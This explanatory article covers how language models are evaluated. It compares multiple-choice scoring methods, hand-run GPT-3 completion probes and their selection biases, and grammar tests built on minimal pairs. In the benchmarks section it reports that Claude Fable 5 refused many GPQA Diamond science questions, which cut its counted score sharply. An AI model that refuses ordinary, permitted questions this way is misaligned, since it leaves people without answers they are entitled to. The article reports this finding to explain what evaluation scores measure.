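# What multiple-choice benchmarks and text-completion probes each show about language models

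## How multiple-choice scoring and text-completion probes work

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmark scores have come from multiple-choice questions, which have one right option and a few wrong ones, called distractors. In a text-completion probe, the tester gives the model some text and either reads the probabilities of possible continuations or examines the continuation it writes. The two kinds of test overlap, since a tester can hide the options of a multiple-choice question and treat each one as a possible continuation. But the same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other on the same fact.

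### From the next token to a whole answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling.

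Whole strings get their probability by multiplication. Suppose that after "The capital of India is" a model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and, once "New" is in place, gives "Delhi" 0.9. The probability of "New Delhi" is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. For an answer *a* with tokens a₁ to aₙ, following a question *q*, the rule is

P(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Long products of this kind get very small, so testers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the string's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it comes to zero, the more probable the string.

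Measuring the probability a model gives to an answer takes little compute. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how to attach the answer to the end of the question, run the model once, and add up the log probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. One run is enough because the model computes its predictions for every position at the same time. The same run also shows whether greedy decoding would have produced exactly that answer, which happens if every token of the answer was the most probable one at its position.

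Which tests are practical depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Testers therefore tend to put a few solved examples before the real question, which makes an answer in the same form the natural continuation. An instruction-trained model has been further trained to follow requests and hold a conversation, so it will usually just answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark covering over 100 languages, can test both kinds of model. For a base model, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to an item's candidate solutions as completions of the prompt. For an instruction-trained model, the tester asks for an answer and reads what the model writes.

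### Four ways to mark one question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a grade-school science question about what the Earth's core mostly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. There are at least four ways to score a model on this question.

In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question, four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The tester runs the model once and compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, ignoring all other tokens. If B, the label for iron, has the highest probability, the model gets the point. Besides knowing about the Earth's core, the model needs to connect iron with the letter B and continue with a letter, which small base models often cannot do.

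Option-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, scores the text of each option instead of its letter. The prompt holds only the question and "Answer:". The tester appends "basalt" and computes its log-probability, does the same for "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and picks the option with the best score. This can take four runs, whereas letter scoring takes one. The options never appear together in the prompt. Gu and colleagues note that the method cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

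When a model is asked to write its choice, the prompt again lists the options, and the model often writes a chain of thought (its reasoning in words) before giving a letter. A program then has to find that letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, searched the text for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then tried a looser pattern, and if both failed, picked an option at random, so an answer the program couldn't read was sometimes marked correct. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the raw outputs, outsiders can hardly separate how well a model follows the format from how often it answers correctly. Testers accept this partly because many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal log-probabilities, which leaves only the written text to mark.

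In a free response, the model gets only the question and writes its own answer. "Iron", "mostly iron, with some nickel" and "an iron alloy" should presumably all count as correct. To grade such answers, a program can look for an exact string, a person can read them, or a second model can judge whether each one means the same as a reference answer, a method called answer matching.

Gu and colleagues found published scores for the same Llama-3 8B model on one science benchmark of 78.6% under letter scoring and 60.2% under option-text scoring, so readers can learn little from a score without knowing the scoring method.

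### Three formulas for option-text scoring

Option-text scoring leaves open what to do with options of different lengths. The simplest rule takes the raw sum:

score(a) = log P(a | q)

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer next. This score favours short answers because each further token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. A correct answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, scores about 0.11, which is lower than a one-word distractor with a probability of 0.2.

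The usual remedy divides by length:

score(a) = log P(a | q) / length(a)

Length can be measured in tokens, characters or bytes. GPT-3's developers used tokens for most tasks. But EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that two models which assign identical probabilities to every string can still get different scores if they split text into tokens differently. Dividing by bytes avoids this problem. Both methods offset the penalty on long answers, but Oostermeijer's *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) shows that they often create a bias towards longer options instead. One likely reason is that the later tokens of a long phrase are often nearly certain once the phrase has begun, so they raise the average. Oostermeijer's alternative uses an explicit prior over answer lengths to compute each option's posterior probability, which removes linear length effects.

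Length is not the only thing that makes a string improbable. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose among a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. People pick the whirlpool bath at once. A language model, though, spreads its probability over all possible strings, and much of what belongs to the right idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is left with little because it is a rare phrase. The third formula corrects for this by dividing the option's probability by its unconditional probability, which in logarithms is a subtraction:

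score(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

Here *u* is a neutral prompt without the question, such as "Answer:". The score measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so rare wording no longer counts against an option. Holtzman and colleagues prefer a neutral prompt that suits the task, such as "because" when the options are causes, since a model's probability estimates are erratic for phrases without context.

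None of the three scoring methods is best on every benchmark. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests of the largest GPT-3 model, the unconditional correction did best on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with 58.0%, against 43.8% for division by length and 33.2% for the raw sum. On HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a short passage, division by length did best with 77.2% and the unconditional correction came last with 53.5%. The raw sum did best on the easier half of ARC, the benchmark that supplied the question about the Earth's core. The underlying theory has also been challenged. If competition between wordings were the only problem, moving more probability onto the listed options should raise accuracy, but Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues report in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that it sometimes does not.

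### An invented example

Suppose each city's name is a single token and, after the words "The capital of Australia is", a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30, Sydney 0.35, Melbourne 0.05 and Perth 0.02. The remaining 0.28 is spread over all the other tokens in the vocabulary, such as "a" or "not".

| Option | Probability | Share among the four | Log-probability | Log-probability per letter |
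|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.42 | −1.20 | −0.150 |
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.49 | −1.05 | −0.175 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.07 | −3.00 | −0.333 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.03 | −3.91 | −0.782 |

Each share is the option's probability divided by the total for all the options, which is 0.72 here. (The rounded shares add up to 1.01.) *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out this formula. Renormalising keeps the options in the same order but hides how much probability the model gave them in total. If the model had given each city a hundredth of these probabilities and put nearly all the rest on other words, the shares would be the same.

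Option-text scoring with the raw sum selects Sydney, so the model scores zero. Greedy decoding also produces Sydney, because the remaining tokens share only 0.28 of the probability and none can reach Sydney's 0.35. Sampling gives Canberra as the next word 30% of the time. In ten independent draws, Canberra has about a 97% chance of appearing at least once, although Sydney will tend to appear more often. Some draws that begin with another word may still reach the right city, as in "not Sydney but Canberra".

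Dividing by the number of letters turns the zero into a one. Canberra now has the best score only because its name has eight letters and Sydney's has six. Dividing by the number of tokens would have changed nothing, since each name is one token. Length also affects scores on real benchmarks. Gu and colleagues noticed that some models do slightly better on a set of yes/no questions under character normalisation, which they attributed to "yes" being one letter longer than "no".

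The unconditional correction may also select Canberra, and for a better reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a bare "Answer:" the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.004 and Canberra 0.001, because Sydney is the more common word. Adding the question then multiplies Sydney's probability by about 88 and Canberra's by 300.

Letter scoring cannot be worked out from this table at all. With the four names in front of it, the model computes fresh probabilities for A, B, C and D, and the sight of "Canberra" on the list might be enough to tip it. Does this model know the capital of Australia? It has clearly picked up something, and it also leans towards a common mistake. A mark of one or zero throws most of that away. (Whether a probability such as 0.30 matches how often the model is right is a separate matter, called calibration.)

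### Why multiple choice became standard

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber trace the multiple-choice format to a 1914 reading test in Kansas. The US Army used it on a large scale in 1917, and it later spread to schools, college admissions and driving permits because machines could score the answer sheets. Language-processing researchers first borrowed questions from human exams and then wrote their own.

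Multiple-choice tests appeal to researchers largely because they are easy to grade. Biderman and colleagues describe a "Key Problem" in grading free text, which is that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. A short list of options avoids this problem. The answer either matches the answer key or does not, no expert has to read it, and two laboratories that run the same setup should get nearly the same number. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used multiple-choice questions for this reason. Other researchers had suggested that the future of testing lay in text that models write themselves, but Hendrycks and colleagues objected that such text is notoriously hard to evaluate.

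MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on human exam results and partly on educated guesses. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%. In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

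By mid-2024 the leading models all scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, so Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to separate their scores again. It has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most with ten options, so random guessing gets about 10% right. They removed the MMLU questions that most of eight small models could answer and added harder problems that require reasoning.

GPQA Diamond is smaller and harder. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the full GPQA set as 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside it got 34% after more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

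Developers still report multiple-choice results in 2026, including scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages. Outside testers also run these benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, with an older Claude model answering the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56%, so a score on a four-option science test can also reflect how often a model refuses to answer.

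### Recognising an answer and producing one

All the option-based methods require the model to pick the best item from a list someone else wrote, whether or not the prompt shows that list. To write an answer, the model has to find it among all the strings it could produce. Balepur and colleagues call these two skills validation and generation. They reject the assumption that a model that picks good answers will also write them, citing work that found models inconsistent between the two. Teachers see the same problem in students who pass a multiple-choice test but whose written answers reveal gaps in their understanding.

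The Canberra model, for example, picks the correct capital when options are scored per letter, but writes "Sydney" under greedy decoding. The reverse can also happen. A model might write "Bathtub", which is a sensible answer to the question about submerging oneself, but raw option-text scoring may still mark the model wrong because it gave too little probability to the correct option, "Whirlpool bath".

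A base model can learn a good deal before it can write a coherent paragraph, so early in training, ranking options may be the only test that yields a usable signal. There is less reason to rely on this test once people use the model mainly to write. Balepur and colleagues found that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 were multiple choice, as were 79% of those on a public leaderboard for open models. They estimated that about 7% of requests in a collection of real ChatGPT requests asked the model to evaluate or compare things.

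## Hand-run completions of GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 with pages of benchmark scores. That summer it began letting outsiders try the model on a web page called the Playground, where a user typed some text, pressed a button and read the continuation. People on the waiting list could play AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Many people ran text-completion probes by hand, often a few dozen at a time, and posted the results on blogs and forums. Much of the public argument about GPT-3 rested on these posts.

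The Playground's temperature setting controls how random the continuation is. At zero, the program uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At 0.7, the default in 2022, it draws tokens at random but favours the probable ones more than it would at a temperature of 1.

### Nonsense questions and "yo be real"

The software engineer Kevin Lacker ran one of the best-known tests. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) added new questions after OpenAI's suggested question-answering prompt, which consisted of five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 correctly wrote that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It got four of five weight comparisons right, but wrote that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. It also wrote that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president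 of the United States in 1600.

Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or say that it didn't know the answer, but warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically. Every question in the standard prompt was followed by a straight answer, so another straight answer was the most likely continuation, whatever the question.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with a new prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two nonsense questions with that reply. The prompt worked on questions that had fooled the model before. Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* examined why, using the token probabilities. After the question about bonks, "yo" had a probability of 35.9% and the next most likely token, "A", had 17.5%. When Sabeti typed the "A" by hand,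 GPT-3 went on to write that a quoit has two bonks. The model could still produce either the rejection or the made-up fact, but the prompt had made the rejection more likely.

Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with thirteen solved examples and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3 treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible and rejected 14 of 15 nonsense ones. The first figure is slightly generous because it includes a question GPT-3 initially rejected, "How does a computer hard drive work?" Both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, which apparently caused the rejection. Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, got a proper answer and counted the item as a success. GPT-3 also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which resembled a nonsense example about rainbows and Hawaii, and half of the questions that were meaningful but unanswerable, such as one asking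 for Larry Page's email password. GPT-3 could roughly distinguish odd questions from ordinary ones, but its answers depended partly on surface wording.

The prompt returned in 2022, after Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender published a set of absurd exchanges in *The Economist* as evidence that GPT-3 was fluent but hollow. A LessWrong user called rictic responded in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022). rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be real or nonsensical, made only one attempt, with default settings, and published it unedited. GPT-3 told the two kinds apart, which rictic took to refute the claim that it could not.

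One commenter objected that warning a model about nonsense makes the nonsense much easier to spot. The commenter guessed that a model might start with a 1 in 10,000 expectation that a question is nonsense, but about 1 in 3 if the prompt has warned of it. If the model must reach 80% before it objects, the warned model has to move from odds of 1:2 to 4:1, which takes evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of 8. The unwarned model has to move from 1:9,999 to 4:1, a factor of about 40,000. A simple cue, such as two words that rarely occur together, might be enough evidence for the warned model but is unlikely to be enough for the unwarned one. So rictic's result shows that GPT-3 could sort questions when asked to, but not that it understood them well enough to object unprompted.

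### Davis's three kinds of answer

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, since a person might say "yo be real" to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. Davis (2022) therefore told GPT-3 to answer the question if it knew the answer, to say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and to say "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. He gave one example of each reply and published every question he ran with the new prompt.

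GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It wrote "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's license, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it gave an answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged, from a very small sample, that it sorted the three categories better than chance but not reliably.

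The five right answers are weaker evidence than they look, because all seven questions had only two possible answers and tossing a coin would get at least five right 23% of the time. In one pair of questions, GPT-3 correctly wrote that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, but it wrote the same about April 7, so its correct answer may not show that it knew the date.

In a side test, Davis ran some of the questions with rictic's prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know" as a reply. GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones where it had previously used that reply. In GPT-3's favor, then, the reply was partly related to its errors, although it also gave that reply to questions a child could answer. Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy takes far more questions.

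### Can samples prove that a model knows something?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, and Davis had already criticized GPT-3 in August 2020 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review. They had no access to the model, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer decides to wear a bathing suit to court.

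Marcus and Davis knew that rewording such items could lead GPT-3 to answer them correctly. They recast the juice story as a question with two options, a dangerous mixture or a safe one, and GPT-3 chose the safe one. The model had failed a completion test and passed a multiple-choice test on the same fact, though random guessing would pass the multiple-choice test half the time. Marcus and Davis argued that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. A correct answer that appears only when the questioner already knows it doesn't help someone who wants advice about drinks.

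The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a single successful sample shows that a model has some knowledge, but failures never show that the knowledge is missing, because they may come from a bad prompt or bad settings. Sabeti, who experimented with story prompts, likewise wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

The first half needs some arithmetic. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* samples is

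P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and ten samples, this gives the 0.97 of the invented Canberra example, where a tester who used only greedy decoding would wrongly report that the knowledge was missing. But on a yes/no question, a guesser who knows nothing has a 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999, chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. That is higher than the chance for the model with p = 0.3, so at least one right answer in ten tries at a yes/no question is no evidence of knowledge.

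On a question with a thousand equally likely answers, the guesser's chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 0.01, so that result is roughly 98 times as probable from the model with p = 0.3 as from the guesser. One success is therefore good evidence only when blind guessing would rarely have produced the answer in the number of tries made. Tries with other prompts count too, so ten prompts with ten samples each give a guesser a hundred chances. The evidence also depends on the prompt not revealing the answer and on the person choosing the sample not using knowledge the model lacks. It also helps to ask a nearly identical question with a different answer, as Davis did with the eclipse.

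A 2020 LessWrong thread on how well GPT-3 could reason includes an example that fails several of these conditions. One user asked AI Dungeon how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each. After about twenty tries, most of which gave 4, the game produced "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." Someone guessing whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would hit 8 at least once in twenty tries 88% of the time. Another user put the heading "Exercise 11" above the same question, as in a textbook, and got the answer eight with a sensible explanation. This second result is better evidence, but it would be stronger with a record of how many attempts it took and whether the heading also worked with other numbers.

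The same thread has an example that supports Gwern's view. A user addressed GPT-3 as Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies were on three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 answered eight as Hawking, then wrote the user's next line, which corrected the answer to three. It may have copied the "three" from the question. But a model trained to imitate text has to write mistakes for characters who make them, so a wrong answer does not prove that it could not have given the right one.

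The second half of the argument, that failures prove nothing, is correct across all possible prompts, since nobody can try them all, but it is too strong for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. If each sample had a 1% chance of being right, 300 independent samples would all fail less than 5% of the time, so 300 failures make it likely that the true rate is below 1%. Few people in 2020 drew that many samples. Researchers later systematically drew many samples from models they had deliberately damaged.

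The answers were also often not independent of each other. Earlier answers in a session stay in the prompt, and a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* noted that one silly answer makes the next more likely. Gwern reran another user's questions there with different settings, and GPT-3 soon began one answer after another with "There is no record of". Many of those answers were right, but they were not independent successes.

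### Selected examples and missing settings

This arithmetic requires the number of tries, which posts often left out. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, another LessWrong thread, listed ways users could fool themselves. They could retry until something good appeared or trim a dull ending. They then shared the interesting transcripts, and readers passed on the most striking ones. Gwern replied in the thread that critics also select their examples, and that a poor prompt at temperature zero can make a model repeat a wrong answer forever.

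Marcus and Davis were unusually open about how they selected their prompts. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, they published all 157 of their tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon and dropped those it handled well, without keeping count.

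The full record also shows how much the printed examples depended on the settings, because most prompts were run at both temperature zero and a more random setting. In the magazine, GPT-3's solution for getting a wide table through a doorway was to saw the door in half. At the other setting, its solution was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The magazine also printed a story about lemonade stirred with a cigarette that changed subject to the Cremation Association of North America, while the other setting gave an acceptable ending. The grape juice prompt produced a failure at both settings. Some of the marking was harsh. In one story, a diner who had just tried to drink soup with his eyeglasses asked a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does it in a restaurant.

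Retesting only old failures introduced another kind of selection. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the published failures on a newer GPT-3 and got four correct answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that such a test can detect improvement but not deterioration. With random sampling, some old failures would become successes even if the model had not changed. They ran 80 examples from the whole set and counted 40 successes (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, but it now answered that five frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, when the correct number was seven. Their strict marking may hide some of the progress. The page for Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) describes the work as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and the work omits about ten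 correct answers to one story.

Settings affected the results even when the poster was honest. Some versions of AI Dungeon generated the first reply with the older GPT-2, so a user could be judging the wrong model. Playground users could also request several completions and keep the one to which the model gave the highest total probability. This is fair if the poster discloses it, because the choice is based on the model's own probabilities, but it tests a different procedure from drawing a single sample.

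### Fluency without stable skills

After running a GPT-based bot and reading tens of thousands of samples, the blogger nostalgebraist was unwilling to credit these models with stable skills. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that its author no longer fully endorsed, nostalgebraist agrees with Gwern that prompting can badly understate a model's abilities. GPT-3 learned to continue text by many kinds of people, including ignorant ones, so part of its task is to make mistakes where those writers would. But prompting can also exaggerate the gains from size. A larger model is better at guessing which task the prompt sets, and observers may credit the whole improvement to skill at the task itself.

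A success rate also doesn't show how a model failed. A student who gets half of a maths test right has usually learned half of the material, but a language model might be able to solve every problem and still fail half of them because of small changes in wording, or because an early error led it to imitate a weak student. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies but is later alive in a hospital, and the text then breaks off into a cheerful review. To nostalgebraist, larger models only went longer before such a collapse, and nothing in the samples looked like a store of skills that the model drew on when needed.

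This rests on one reader's impressions, and some of the measurements in the same discussion fit Gwern's view better. nostalgebraist fed GPT-2 models a list of US presidents with their dates and checked where the correct next name ranked among the predictions. In small models it was often in the top ten but not first, so reading only the generated text would have missed it. janus, another researcher who worked closely with these models, replied that GPT-3 sorted five integers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task, 50% after ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation and had no solved examples. A random ordering is right once in 120 tries, so the ability was clearly present even at 28%, but anyone who had tried only the plain description would have greatly underestimated it.

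janus nevertheless agreed that GPT-3 had no central set of skills that worked across prompts. The two camps were closer on the facts than their tone suggests. If knowing something means that some reasonable prompt brings it out well above chance, GPT-3 knew a great deal. If it means that a user can rely on the answer however the question comes, GPT-3 knew much less, and that was the standard Marcus and Davis had in mind.

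### What changed after GPT-3

The models in these posts are long out of date. The draft predicted that larger language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that prediction was wrong. Developers now train models to answer questions and hold conversations, so users rarely have to disguise a question as a textbook exercise. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reported that, without any "yo be real" prompt, it handled a list of questions that had tripped up GPT-3.

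Models kept accepting nonsense questions for years after GPT-3, though. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that on BullshitBench, a test of nonsense questions, models from every developer accepted the premise at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time. Arena, describing a later 100-question version, found that extended reasoning made most other model families worse at detecting nonsense. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models failed on questions that have no answer. Arena explained Claude's lead by saying that developers can train this ability directly and that size or reasoning alone does not produce it.

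## Testing grammar by question and by sentence probability

Linguists run text-completion probes with much tighter controls than the Playground users had. Their main tool is the minimal pair, a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single grammatical feature. For example, replacing "are" with "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" gives the ungrammatical half of a pair. The tester computes the probability a model gives to each sentence, without asking it any questions about grammar. The model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable.

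This pair is harder than it looks, because the noun next to the verb is singular. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that a program that only counts runs of up to four words could not solve it. They report that on such sentences GPT-2, a small model from 2019, always gave the grammatical verb the higher probability after a plural subject, and did so 79% of the time after a singular one. People asked to produce the verb get it right 85% of the time. Any general preference for "is" or "are" also affects this comparison, so testers can keep the verb the same and change the subject instead. Tested this way, GPT-2 scored 100% for "is" and 95% for "are".

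When sentence probability is used to test grammar, the two sentences compared must match closely. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

### Asking about a sentence or measuring it

An alternative to comparing sentence probabilities is to ask the model which sentence is correct. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches in four experiments on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 family.

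| Task | Direct measurement | Question prompt | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" at the end of a sentence about butterflies | What word is most likely to come next? | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| Compare two words | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is more likely? | 395 pairs |
| Judge a sentence | Probabilities of both sentences in a minimal pair | Is this a good sentence of English? | 735 pairs |
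| Compare two sentences | The same as for judging | Which of these two sentences is better? | The same 735 pairs |

Each question had three forms. One was short and came right before the text, another was an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and the third put the question after the text.

Direct measurement gave the best score in nearly every comparison, with a few exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when it got the instruction. A small follow-up in Chinese had the opposite result. When comparing two sentences, one GPT-3.5 model scored 0.6 by direct measurement and 0.8 with the question prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that the question's wording helped the model by giving it some Chinese to read first, which direct measurement did not. If so, a sentence's probability can also understate what a model has learned.

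The sentence-judging experiment did not test the two methods on quite equal terms. A model only had to rank two sentences for the direct score, but had to judge each sentence correctly on its own for the question score. When Hu and Levy put both sentences into the prompt, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance. Part of the advantage of direct measurement therefore came from comparing sentences, and questions that allowed the same comparison would have shared it.

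Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they took the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers under each method, then correlated the two sets of differences. (For word prediction, they used the log-probability of the actual last word instead.) Broadly, the correlation weakened as the wording put more distance between the text and the answer. It also weakened with each change of task, from predicting a word to comparing two words, then judging a sentence, then comparing two sentences. This makes sense because with a short question in front of it, the butterfly sentence still ends in "wings", so the task is close to ordinary next-word prediction. In the last experiment, the model must write "1" or "2", which requires turning what it has learned about English into a choice between two digits.

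### The dispute over eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used only questions in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. The sentences covered eight phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement and the order of adjectives, and half were ungrammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times. Eighty native speakers each judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times per sentence.

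| Model | Accuracy | All "yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because the sentences were split evenly between grammatical and ungrammatical. Every model accepted more than half of the ungrammatical sentences, but accepted the grammatical ones more often, by 11 to 18 percentage points. The models were therefore slightly sensitive to grammar but strongly biased towards answering "yes".

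When asked about the same sentence again, the models also changed their answers about a fifth of the time. Taking each model's more frequent answer did not help, because it raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%. The human participants did well on both kinds of sentence and improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were not sensitive to the violations and that there was no good reason to adopt them as theories of human language.

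Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same material in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, a letter to PNAS, the journal that had published the study. They wrote a matching partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities that the two davinci models assigned to the sentences in each pair. Both models scored at or near the ceiling on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. For example, "The cake that the boy who the dog chased baked burned" is grammatical, but dropping "baked" makes it ungrammatical. Most readers struggle to notice the error, and the human participants scored 47.1% on this phenomenon, slightly worse than guessing.

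The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 in magnitude. This is stronger evidence than the pass rate, because people did not always agree with the answer key. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical.

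Hu and colleagues then noticed that people in the original study had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had written open-ended answers. When they told four models to reply with C or N, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not included, were more accurate than people according to the original answer key. The two davinci models' answers stayed near chance, even though text-davinci-003 had lost its bias and its probabilities ranked almost all the pairs correctly.

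In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, the critics Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) examined the raw replies. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and this had been counted as a correct C. When such replies were marked wrong, people scored higher than both davinci models. The critics accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, but suggested, without direct evidence, that these models might have seen the test sentences, which were online by then. They also pointed to a GPT-4 reply that called one sentence both correct and incorrect. In a further paper, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) concluded that size matters but that larger models still did not comprehend language as well as people.

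### Single sentences and pairs

In *Reply to Hu et al* (PNAS, 2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected mainly to the use of sentence pairs, with details in the longer paper. Hu and colleagues had compared people's judgments of single sentences with models' rankings of two sentences, which the critics called a double standard. A person can reject "The keys to the cabinet is" without seeing "The keys to the cabinet are".

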